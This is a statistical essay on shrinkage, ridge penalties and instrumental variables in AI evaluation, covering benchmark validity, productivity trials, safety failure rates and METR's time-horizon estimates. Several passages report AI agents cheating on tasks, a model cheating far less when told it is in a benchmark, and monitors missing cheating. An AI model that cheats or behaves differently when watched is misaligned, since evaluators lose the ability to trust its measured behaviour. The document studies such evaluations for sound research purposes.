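A ridge penalty can steady an estimate from a weak instrument but cannot repair an invalid one. To see when the same reasoning applies to AI systems, it helps to write the case for a penalty as an argument with four premises:

1. Instability: the estimate varies widely between samples because the data barely constrain it.
2. Constraint: the penalty supplies the constraint that the data lack.
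3. Target: the shrinkage target is close enough to the truth for the variance to fall by more than the squared bias rises.
4. Identification: with unlimited data, the unpenalised estimate would converge to the quantity of interest.

If all four conditions hold, the penalised estimate has a lower MSE, and the gain can be large. Analysts can check for instability by resampling the data, and a heavy enough penalty will stabilise almost any estimate. But evidence about the target and identification usually has to come from outside the sample. An estimate can therefore easily meet the instability and constraint conditions, look precise, and still be wrong.

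### Four situations

Suppose an AI agent completes a task in four of five attempts. If its true success rate is 60%, it will do at least this well about a third of the time, so the observed 80% is an imprecise estimate. Shrinking it towards the agent's average on similar tasks may well bring it closer to the truth. Identification holds if the five attempts are typical of the ones we care about. All four premises can therefore hold even though the estimate divides by five, a known number that isn't close to zero.

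A benchmark that barely responds to the property of interest is a closer match. Suppose we know that two reference models differ by one unit of some capability, and the stronger one scores b points higher. If a new model scores a points above the weaker one, we estimate that it is a/b units above it. Suppose the true value of b is 2 and the true value of a is 3, so the correct answer is 1.5 units. With 1,000 questions and scores near 80%, b has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so we could easily measure it as 4, 1 or −1. If we measure a as 3, the corresponding estimates are 0.75, 3 and −3 units.

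This is the same ratio as the one-instrument 2SLS estimate, so Gleser and Hwang's theorem about infinite intervals also applies. The ratio magnifies violations of its assumptions in the same way. If some test questions leaked into the new model's training data and added 2 points to its score, the estimate rises by 1. On a benchmark that separated the reference models by 20 points instead of 2, the same leak would add 0.1.

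When two causes are correlated, as training compute and release date are for AI models, estimates of their separate effects are unstable. As with Hoerl and Kennard's correlated regressors, ridge improves these estimates if the true coefficients are similar in size and worsens them if they are far apart.

Confounding is a different problem from weak identification. Suppose people take their hardest problems to the strongest model. Its success rate in usage logs may then be lower than a weaker model's, and with millions of logged conversations, the estimated gap can be precise but have the wrong sign. Shrinking the gap towards zero happens to reduce the error here, but no penalty can reverse the sign.

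| Situation | Instability | Constraint | Target | Identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few trials | Yes | Yes | Often available from similar tasks | Yes, if the attempts are typical |
| Proxy that barely responds | Yes | Yes | Needs outside knowledge | Only if nothing else moves the score |
| Two causes that move together | Yes, for the split | Yes | Rarely known | Only if they sometimes move apart and no third cause interferes |
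| Confounded score | Often not | No, the missing information is about the confounder | Right only by luck | No |

### Indicators and instruments

A benchmark score measures capability, but it is not an instrument in the econometric sense. An instrument shifts the variable being studied, as quarter of birth shifts schooling in the schooling example. With a benchmark, capability shifts the score, and raising the score by leaking the answers does not change capability. Psychologists call this kind of measure an indicator of a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly.

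Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results are inferences about capability rather than direct measurements of it. Most evaluations, they point out, implicitly use the simplest psychometric model:

score = capability + error

where the error averages zero and is unrelated to capability. They think AI systems break this assumption, because phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context shift scores systematically. A benchmark usually has one phrasing per question, and the same people or pipeline wrote all of them, so errors due to phrasing need not average out over questions.

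Jo and Wilson then applied four psychometric models to the answers of seven open-source language models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. Average accuracy and a model that adjusts for question difficulty mostly ranked the systems alike. But one Qwen model, equally accurate on two tasks, had a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning depended even more on the assumptions. The same answers produced markedly higher estimates when the analysis allowed a lack of world knowledge to explain some of the wrong ones.

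Indicators have an assumption that plays a similar role to exogeneity. In a factor model, a few hidden factors drive many test items, and *Discovery*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the items become independent once those factors are held fixed. This assumption fails if two items share anything else, such as a format. The chapter also describes a rival account in which items influence one another directly, with no common cause, and notes that the two can be hard to tell apart from data.

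A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), part of the evidence for this is that its scores correlate with tests of similar properties and only with those. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces this idea to an account that defines a construct by its relations to other constructs. A rival account focuses instead on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation and use.

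In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to extract such constructs from the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's number of parameters. So part of the correlation comes from bigger models doing better on nearly all the subtasks.

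Kearns fitted five hidden factors, with and without model size as a cause of them, and with either a straight-line or an S-shaped relation between factors and scores. In the standard version, with a straight line and no size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. In the version with an S-shaped relation and size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so most of the change seems to come from the curve, although Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size that the new method removes. Adding size improved the two fit measures that penalise complexity and slightly worsened the others.

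Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each subtask in turn, fitting on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicting the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The gain over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on temporal sequences.

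Model size looks more like an instrument than a benchmark score does, because developers set it before training and it shifts capability. But in Kearns's standard version, the two largest factors both correlated with size. Using size as an instrument for one capability would therefore attribute the effects of other capabilities to that one.

### Noise that acts like a ridge penalty

Indicators can produce ridge's bias without anyone adding a penalty. Let x be a model's true capability and y an outcome that depends on it, such as success at customers' tasks:

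y = βx + u

We observe only a score, x₁ = x + e₁, where the error e₁ has variance s² and is unrelated to x and u. A regression of y on the score has a slope of Cov(x₁,y)/Var(x₁). The noise adds nothing to the covariance, because it is unrelated to y, but it adds s² to the variance. In a large sample the slope is therefore

Cov(x,y) / (Var(x) + s²) = β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + s²)

The coefficient from a ridge regression of y on the true capability x, with a penalty of λ per observation, converges to Cov(x,y)/(Var(x) + λ). Measuring x with noise of variance s² biases an unpenalized regression exactly as much as a penalty of λ = s² would. Statisticians call this bias towards zero "attenuation".

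Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the models' true accuracies centre on 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of x is then 25, and chance in answering 100 questions adds noise with a variance of about 24, so the estimated slope is 51% of its true value. Using 1,000 questions would raise this to 91%, but testing more models would only make the estimate of the halved slope more precise.

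Noise also lowers the sampling variance of the slope much less than ridge does. If x and u have variance 1, β is 1 and s² is 0.25, using the noisy score lowers this variance by 4% compared with a regression on the true capability. A ridge penalty of the same strength, applied to the true capability, would lower it by about 30%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes task difficulty using human completion times, which are noisy explanatory variables of this sort.

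### A second score as an instrument

A second noisy score can undo attenuation. Let x₂ = x + e₂ be the model's score on another benchmark of the same capability, and use it as an instrument for x₁. In a large sample the ratio of covariances is

Cov(x₂,y) / Cov(x₂,x₁) = β Var(x) / [Var(x) + Cov(e₁,e₂)]

If the two errors are independent, the last covariance is zero and the ratio equals β. The second score doesn't cause the first, but 2SLS uses only covariances, so it is enough that both reflect x. We can check relevance, which means that the scores correlate, but not exogeneity, which means that e₂ is unrelated to both e₁ and u.

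A true weak-instrument problem can arise here in benchmark data. In the example with 100 questions per benchmark, the two scores have a correlation of 0.51. With 30 models, the concentration parameter is about 10.6, so the estimate would be rather unstable. A ridge penalty would stabilize it, but partly by reintroducing attenuation. Adding λ = 24 to the denominator, as in Rajkumar's estimator, shrinks the estimate to 51% of the true slope, which is the same attenuation the second score was meant to correct.

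If benchmark questions leak into the training data, the errors in the two scores may no longer be independent. Suppose both benchmarks were on the web, and each model's exposure to them raises both of its scores by the same amount. If this amount has a variance of 10 across models and is unrelated to capability, the two errors have a covariance of 10, and the ratio converges to 25/35, or 71%, of the true slope. That is better than the 42% from regressing on one score, but adding more models won't remove the remaining bias.

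The leak also makes the instrument look stronger on a first-stage test, even though the instrument is no longer exogenous. It raises the correlation between the scores from 0.51 to 0.59 and the concentration parameter from 10.6 to 16.3. The leak can bias the estimated slope away from zero as well as toward it. If the true slope is 0.5 and y is a third benchmark that the leak inflates by the same amount, the estimate converges to 0.64.

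This weakens a common argument for using many benchmarks. Kearns suggests that even if individual benchmarks have problems such as contamination, many separate measurements should improve the estimate "simply by the law of large numbers". Averaging reduces independent errors, but the effect of a leak common to every benchmark stays in the average. Such a leak also raises the correlations that researchers take as evidence of validity. Similarly, splitting one benchmark into halves can correct for luck in which questions a model got right, but the halves still share a format, authors and any leak that affected the whole benchmark.

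### Random access as an instrument

AI research has one clear case of an instrument in the original sense. Keener or more productive workers may be more likely to try an AI assistant, so researchers assign access at random and treat the assignment as an instrument for use. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) treats such trials, where some people ignore their assignment, as a leading application of instrumental variables. Dividing the effect of access on the outcome by its effect on use gives the average effect of use for compliers, the people who use the tool if offered it but not otherwise.

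Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three company experiments with GitHub Copilot in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The 2022–2023 version they studied suggested code as developers typed. At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group of developers got access months before the rest. At an anonymous electronics manufacturer, teams got access in random order over about six weeks. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review.

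| Company | Developers | Take-up after access | Effect of use on pull requests | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 8.5% in two weeks, 42.5% after reminders | 27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | Over 60% within two months | 17.9% | 18.7 |
| Anonymous company | 3,054 | Rose steadily, then levelled off | 54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | | 26.1% | 10.3 |

The combined 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. An earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after it laid off 42% of the participants, gave an estimate of −39% with a standard error of 37. Including it would lower the combined estimate to 21.3%.

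Low take-up did not make access a weak instrument at Microsoft. Even in the first two weeks, when 8.5% of the treated group and about 0.5% of the control group had the tool, a rough calculation gives a first-stage F of about 70. It would still be about 30 if everyone in each team that was assigned together had made the same choice. The estimates are noisy mainly because output varies widely between developers and weeks. Before the experiment, Microsoft developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

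Low take-up dilutes the effect of access. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, access raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8, and use raised them by an estimated 22.2%, with a standard error of 22.0. Converting the effect of access into the effect of use multiplied both the estimate and its standard error by about 5.7, so the evidence became no stronger or weaker. As with the training-course letter, the conversion would also multiply any direct effect of the invitation email by the same factor.

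The instrument can also weaken over time. After Microsoft opened Copilot to everyone, adoption in the control group rose to 64.0% by January 2024, against 75.6% in the treated group. Cui and colleagues note that the instrument's relevance would eventually fail if the analysis kept adding later weeks, so they gave more weight to periods when adoption differed most between the groups. At Microsoft, this changed the estimate from 10.5%, with a standard error of 24.8, to the 27.4% in the table. The weighting halves the standard error without a shrinkage target, but if the effect changed over time, the result mostly describes the weeks with the largest adoption gap.

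Take-up was more uneven in a larger experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Over 90% of the workers with access tried it, but they used it in only 41% of weeks on average, and firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. The estimated reduction was 3.6 hours when access was used as an instrument for regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks.

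The larger figure depends on how use is defined. The two figures imply that access made about 36% of workers regular users, and the calculation attributes the entire saving to them. But access also led roughly half of the treated group to use the tool occasionally. If each of those workers saved half an hour a week, the saving per regular user would be about 2.9 hours instead of 3.6. Exogeneity fails here even though assignment was random, because access also affected email time through occasional use.

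An average effect for compliers can also hide opposite effects. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave Alibaba's customer-service agents access to an assistant whose suggestions they could ignore. Using it made service faster and raised customer ratings on average, but the agents with the best previous ratings got worse ratings and more repeat contacts from customers.

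Randomisation only helps with the people and tasks that enter the experiment. From August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 open-source developers submit tasks they planned to do, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some people declined to take part. Among new recruits, AI cut task time by an estimated 4%, with a 95% interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

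METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing tasks and developers are those where AI would save the most. If so, a ridge penalty towards zero would make the estimate more stable but move it further from the true value.

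## Shrinkage when an AI system has been tested only a few times

The case for a penalty is strongest when measurements are unbiased but scarce. Suppose a new model fails 6 of 20 safety trials. Comparable models fail 10% of the time on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The new model's true rate could be 30%, or it could be lower, with some of the failures due to chance.

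The earlier one-number formula keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + v) of the distance from the target. τ² is 0.05², or 0.0025, and v, the sampling variance of a failure rate from 20 trials, averages about 0.0044 over the group. The fraction is therefore about 0.36, and the model's estimate is 10% + 0.36 × 20 points, or about 17%.

If the true rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, this is the exact Bayesian answer. The group then counts as 35 extra trials with 3.5 failures, which gives 9.5 failures in 55 trials. A model that failed 60 of 200 trials would get an estimate of 27%, because the same 35 extra trials would have less weight.

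### How the data set the target and the pull

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the 10% target or the 5-point spread. Empirical Bayes estimates both from the results of the whole group. The average observed rate gives the target. Observed rates vary partly because the models differ and partly by chance, so estimating the spread requires subtracting the variance due to chance. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, their variance is 0.0069. Chance accounts for 0.0044 of that, which leaves 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 5 points.

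This subtraction doesn't work with a single unknown number, because the part due to chance could be much larger or smaller than v. Over many models, these differences average out.

The James–Stein estimator is the classic example, and Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, derive it in this way. For k independent normal estimates x₁ to xₖ, each with variance v, and a target of zero, it is

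shrunk xⱼ = [1 − (k − 2)v / (x₁² + … + xₖ²)] × xⱼ

The formula barely changes the estimates if they are far from zero compared with their noise, because the sum of squares is then large. If noise explains most of the sum, the formula pulls them strongly towards zero. When shrinking towards the group average instead of zero, k − 3 replaces k − 2, and the guarantee of a lower total MSE needs at least four estimates instead of three.

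The group has to be reasonably large for the data to give a good estimate of how far to pull each model's rate toward the group average. If ten models have 20 trials each and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed rates will vary less than chance alone would predict in roughly a quarter of such groups. Empirical Bayes then estimates the true spread as zero and gives every model the group average.

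Shrinkage does suit some groups of AI models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs). If each model had 475 independent runs, the standard deviation of the true rates is only about 2 percentage points. With 20 runs per model, shrinking each rate almost all the way to the 11% average would have cut the typical error from 7 points to about 2.

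### Thousands of questions and fewer than 200 models

A benchmark can also be short of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a paper from August 2026, collected answers from up to 192 language models to 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. The two-parameter version is

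P(rewarded answer) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of giving the answer that the benchmark rewards, usually the safe one. Discrimination sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3.

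Each question's a and b must be estimated from fewer than 200 pass-or-fail results. If a question divides the models perfectly, so that every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better and the estimate of a grows without limit. For questions that are far too easy or too hard, the estimate of b can also diverge to infinity. Choosing the most discriminating questions for a short test makes the problem worse, because it favours questions whose estimates of a are too high by chance.

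Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on the discrimination, a, and a normal prior on the intercept, −ab. The normal prior is a ridge penalty, and the log-normal prior works much like a ridge penalty on the logarithm of a. To test the effect, they split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. They measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other half, averaging over ten random splits.

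| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The improvement is large, but retention measures stability rather than accuracy. A prior strong enough to give every question the same discrimination would give 100% retention. Somewhat reassuringly, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the priors left most parameter estimates unchanged and mainly affected the extreme ones.

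Tests on models left out of the fitting are more informative about accuracy. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model's estimated ability predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. At 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. All of these results use the priors, so they don't show how much the priors contributed.

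The method also shrinks the models' estimated abilities, because each θ has a standard normal prior. A question with discrimination a provides the most information, a²/4, when the model has an even chance of passing it. Ten such questions with a = 1 provide 2.5 units of information and the prior provides 1, so the estimate keeps about 71% of the model's distance from the average. With a = 2, it keeps about 91%. A short test therefore makes an unusual model look more ordinary, unless the questions discriminate well.

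### Better targets than the group average

Shrinking toward the group average pulls every member's estimate toward the same value, however much the members differ. Li and Ignatiadis instead shrink each estimate toward a machine's prediction for that member. Their method, prediction-powered adaptive shrinkage, suits problems with a few trustworthy labels and many machine-made ones, such as safety tests in which people check some transcripts and an AI judge scores them all.

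The first step corrects each average of trustworthy labels for an unrepresentative sample. If the machine gives the labelled cases higher scores than the unlabelled ones, the labelled cases are probably better than is typical, so the method lowers their average. This reduces the variance without adding bias. The second step shrinks the corrected average towards the machine's average score on the unlabelled cases, giving the corrected average a weight of ω/(ω + variance). The method chooses one ω for all the problems by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total squared error.

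Li and Ignatiadis tried this on the average star ratings of 200 food products and on the share of spirals in 122 groups of galaxies. They hid 80% of the labels, repeated the random split 200 times, and compared the estimates with values from the full data. For the ratings, they used a language model with and without extra training on reviews of other products. The table gives the MSE multiplied by 1,000.

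| Estimate | Ratings, untuned model | Ratings, tuned model | Galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the labels | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Average of the predictions | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Corrected average | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Corrected, shrunk to group average | 9.3 | 6.3 | 0.98 |
| Corrected, shrunk to predictions | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

For the untuned model and the galaxies, most of the gain came from the correction, which involves no shrinkage. Shrinkage nearly halved the remaining error when the predictions were good. In a simulation with a flawed predictor, shrinking the uncorrected averages directly towards the predictions raised their MSE by 21%.

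Data can also be scarce when the group consists of people who judge AI systems. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which predict how human raters would score an answer. Raters use the scale differently, but each provides only a few ratings. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 raters to convert the reward model's score into that rater's 0-to-100 score. Raj then used empirical Bayes to shrink the lines towards the average line.

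On ratings left out of the fitting, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for all raters, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater and 23.33 with shrunken lines. Raj reports a total improvement of 8.6%, but most of it came from letting the raters differ. Shrinkage reduced the error of the separate lines by only 1.7%. The method also made predictions worse with two of three reward models built on Llama-style language models and trained to score coherence.

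### When the unusual model is the dangerous one

The James–Stein guarantee covers the total error over a group, but a decision to release a model concerns that model alone. Suppose the group in the opening example consists of 17 models, sixteen with a true failure rate of 8.75% and one with a true rate of 30%. The average is still 10% and the standard deviation is still 5 points. With 20 trials each and a weight of 0.36, shrinkage cuts the total MSE by 64%. But it raises the MSE for the model with the 30% rate by 67%, and the estimate for that model averages about 17%, which is 13 points below its true rate.

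With these settings, shrinkage lowers the MSE for any model whose true failure rate is between about 4% and 24%, and raises it for models outside that range. It overstates the failure rates of the safest models and understates those of the least safe, and an evaluator will usually worry more about the understated rates.

In real data too, shrinkage can reduce a group's overall error without improving every individual estimate. In the tests by Li and Ignatiadis, the full method brought between 67% and 81% of the individual estimates closer to the truth than the plain average of the labels, and the rest did not improve. For 77% of raters in Raj's study, shrinkage did better than a separately fitted line.

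A common target can be far from some models' rates. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the tracker's highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Any common target will be at least 31 percentage points from the rate for either GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

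Empirical Bayes adapts to a group this varied. If the average were 20% and the standard deviation 18 points, as the range roughly suggests, it would keep about 84% of the distance between a 20-trial result and the average. The serious errors come when the group contains nothing like the new model. If an analyst had seen only models near the top of the tracker and estimated an average of 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate for a new model that cheated in 10 of 20 runs would be 13%.

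### Ways to protect the outlier

Statisticians have several remedies. The table applies three of them to the opening example, for the model with 6 failures and for an ordinary model with 2.

| Estimate | 2 failures in 20 | 6 failures in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own result | 10% | 30% |
| Empirical Bayes | 10% | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes, shift capped at one standard error | 10% | 23% |
| Prior with sixteen ordinary models and one dangerous one | 9% | 24% |
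| 90th percentile instead of the average | 15% | 24% |

The cap is a limited-translation estimator, which the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris developed in the early 1970s. It shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate by more than a set amount, here 6.6 points. The cap has no effect on models with four or fewer failures. A model with a true failure rate of 8.75% will have more than four failures in only about 3% of cases, so the group loses very little of the benefit of shrinkage.

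Another remedy is to change the shape of the prior. The beta prior makes rates of 30% extremely rare, so an evaluator who uses it attributes most of a bad result to chance. Suppose the evaluator knew instead that one model in 17 has a rate of 30% and the rest have a rate of 8.75%. This prior has the same average and standard deviation, but after 6 failures the model is about 71% likely to have the 30% rate. Priors with heavier tails work similarly, shrinking ordinary results strongly and extreme ones much less. But it is hard to know how heavy the tails should be, because a dozen models that all behave well provide little evidence about how common dangerous ones are.

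Evaluators could also pool only models that resemble one another, but it's hard to know in advance which ones do. Even models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's models in the tracker range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Faisal gives 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The same caution applies to pooling different benchmarks for one model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high ability on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Shrinking a model's two ability estimates towards a single "safety" score would move at least one of them in the wrong direction.

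Item response theory can be used to check whether a model fits the group. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score is normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during an evaluation. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine models, the check flagged 90% of runs in which the model was cautious about one category of harm and 97% of those in which a phrase triggered the caution. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model resembles an ordinary one with a different ability.

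A further remedy starts from the cost of errors. MSE treats an estimate that is 13 points too low like one that is 13 points too high, although missing a dangerous model may be far worse than a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a paper from July 2026, propose a loss that can weigh the two differently. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

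∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, with ε negligible, a tenfold underestimate costs as much as a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2 it costs 4.8 times as much.

They applied the loss to methods for estimating how often small language models produce particular words whose probabilities are between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need billions of samples, and the reference values came from about 4.3 billion samples. At α = 1.5, their new method had the lowest loss on two of three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method did better than the new one because it tends to overestimate.

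So the ranking of estimators depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. Parulekar and Liu designed this loss so that the true probability always has the lowest loss, which means it has no built-in safety margin. An evaluator who wants a margin needs a different rule, such as one that penalizes each point of underestimation nine times as heavily as a point of overestimation. Under that rule, the best figure to report is the 90th percentile of the updated beliefs, as in the last row of the table.

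This kind of margin still depends on the prior. For the model that cheated in 10 of 20 runs, the analyst whose group was too optimistic would report only about 18%.

### Errors that every model shares

A leak that affects every benchmark stays in their average, and pooling models has the same problem. Suppose that every observed rate contains the same bias B:

observed rate = true rate + B + chance error

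The group average then also contains B. Shrinkage reduces each model's distance from that average. B cancels out of this distance but remains in the average, so the final estimate still contains all of B.

Automated monitoring can produce errors like this. UK AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and calls the resulting rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detects.

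If a monitor misses a third of failures in every model, a measured average of 10% corresponds to a true average of 15%. The 17% estimate for the model with 6 recorded failures should then be about 26%, and adding more models to the group would not fix this error. To correct it, the evaluator needs an independent estimate of the share of failures the monitor misses, for example from people who check a random sample of the records.

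The bias can also differ between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in one test environment, telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An analyst who pooled the 7% and 53% figures would treat much of the gap between them as a real difference in how the models behave outside tests.

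## METR's time-horizon estimates and an unintended ridge penalty

A group average can be a poor shrinkage target for an unusual model, but it is at least a typical value. A penalty can also pull estimates towards a value that nobody believes. This happened by mistake in METR's time-horizon estimates, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

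### The curve behind the estimates

The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. For each AI model separately, METR then fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(log h − log t)])

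where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and k is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the item-response curve for safety benchmarks, except that the difficulty of a task is simply log t and the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the question.

The fit should choose the h and k that maximise the log-likelihood, with less weight on tasks from large families of similar tasks. Until March 2026 it maximised this instead:

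C × log-likelihood − k², with C = 10

The second term is a ridge penalty on the slope. Since C multiplies the data's contribution, a smaller C means a heavier penalty. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. In a research note later that month, METR reported that the fix had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Why a smaller slope gave longer horizons

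Let m be the average log task length, and let a be the log-odds of success on a task of that length. The log-odds of success on any task are then a − k(log t − m). They are zero when success is 50% likely, so

log h = m + a/k

Because the slope k is in the denominator, shrinking it moves the horizon away from the middle of the task range. The value of a does not shrink fast enough to cancel this, because a is not penalized and the fit sets it so that the predicted overall success rate matches the observed one. If the penalty pushed k almost to zero, the curve would be nearly flat at the overall success rate. An AI model that passed 60% of the tasks would then get an almost infinite horizon, and one that passed 40% would get a horizon near zero.

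The following example uses tasks spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 16 hours, with a midpoint of 31 minutes. It compares slopes of 0.6 and 0.5 for three AI models, holding each one's overall success rate fixed.

| Overall success | 50% horizon, slope 0.6 | 50% horizon, slope 0.5 | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.6 min | 1.1 min | 10 s | 4 s |
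| 50% | 31 min | 31 min | 3.1 min | 1.9 min |
| 80% | 10.0 h | 14.4 h | 59 min | 54 min |

In the last row, a falls by only 6% when the slope falls by 17%, so the ratio a/k rises. The error in this example is larger than METR's. A 20% correction means that the old figure was 25% too high, and here a slope of 0.53 instead of 0.6 would produce that error. At a doubling time of four months, 25% equals about five or six weeks of progress.

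Ridge IV enlarges the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards zero. METR's penalty acts more like shrinking the first stage, which can inflate the estimate. The penalty made strong and weak AI models look further apart than they were. Because the weak models are mostly older, it would also have made progress look slightly faster.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

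80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/k)

When the 50% horizon h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and 45 minutes at a slope of 0.5. A shallower slope always lowers the multiplier that converts the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For strong AI models, a longer 50% horizon partly offsets this, but for weak models the 50% horizon also falls, which lowers the 80% horizon further. The table shows the same pattern as METR's correction, which changed earlier models' 80% horizons more than recent models'.

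### Pooling the slopes

A slope of zero would mean that an AI model is as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a one-minute task. METR describes shrinking slopes towards zero as not well motivated, but thought that shrinking them towards the average slope might make sense. Predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as this shrinkage got stronger, so METR gave all the AI models the same slope, which is the limit of shrinking towards the average.

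METR compared using a common slope for all AI models with about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For each model, it left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. The common slope predicted best on both measures used, squared error and log-likelihood. The models' true slopes are apparently similar enough that estimating each one separately adds more noise than information.

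METR's figures imply that using a common slope raises the slope for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon in March 2026, from roughly 0.6 to 0.84. This lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96. The old ridge penalty moved both horizons the other way.

Cross-validation can choose a confounded slope because it predicts best. This earlier objection matters less here, since a time horizon is defined as a point on a curve that predicts success. But most tasks are far from any given AI model's horizon, so a curve can predict well on average and still put the 50% point in the wrong place.

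Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by comparing a common slope with separate slopes on data from 26 AI models. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and the common slope did better on 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception, with all tasks weighted equally, was the score that depends only on the estimated 50% horizon, which counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The case for pooling is therefore a little weaker for the 50% horizon than for the whole curve.

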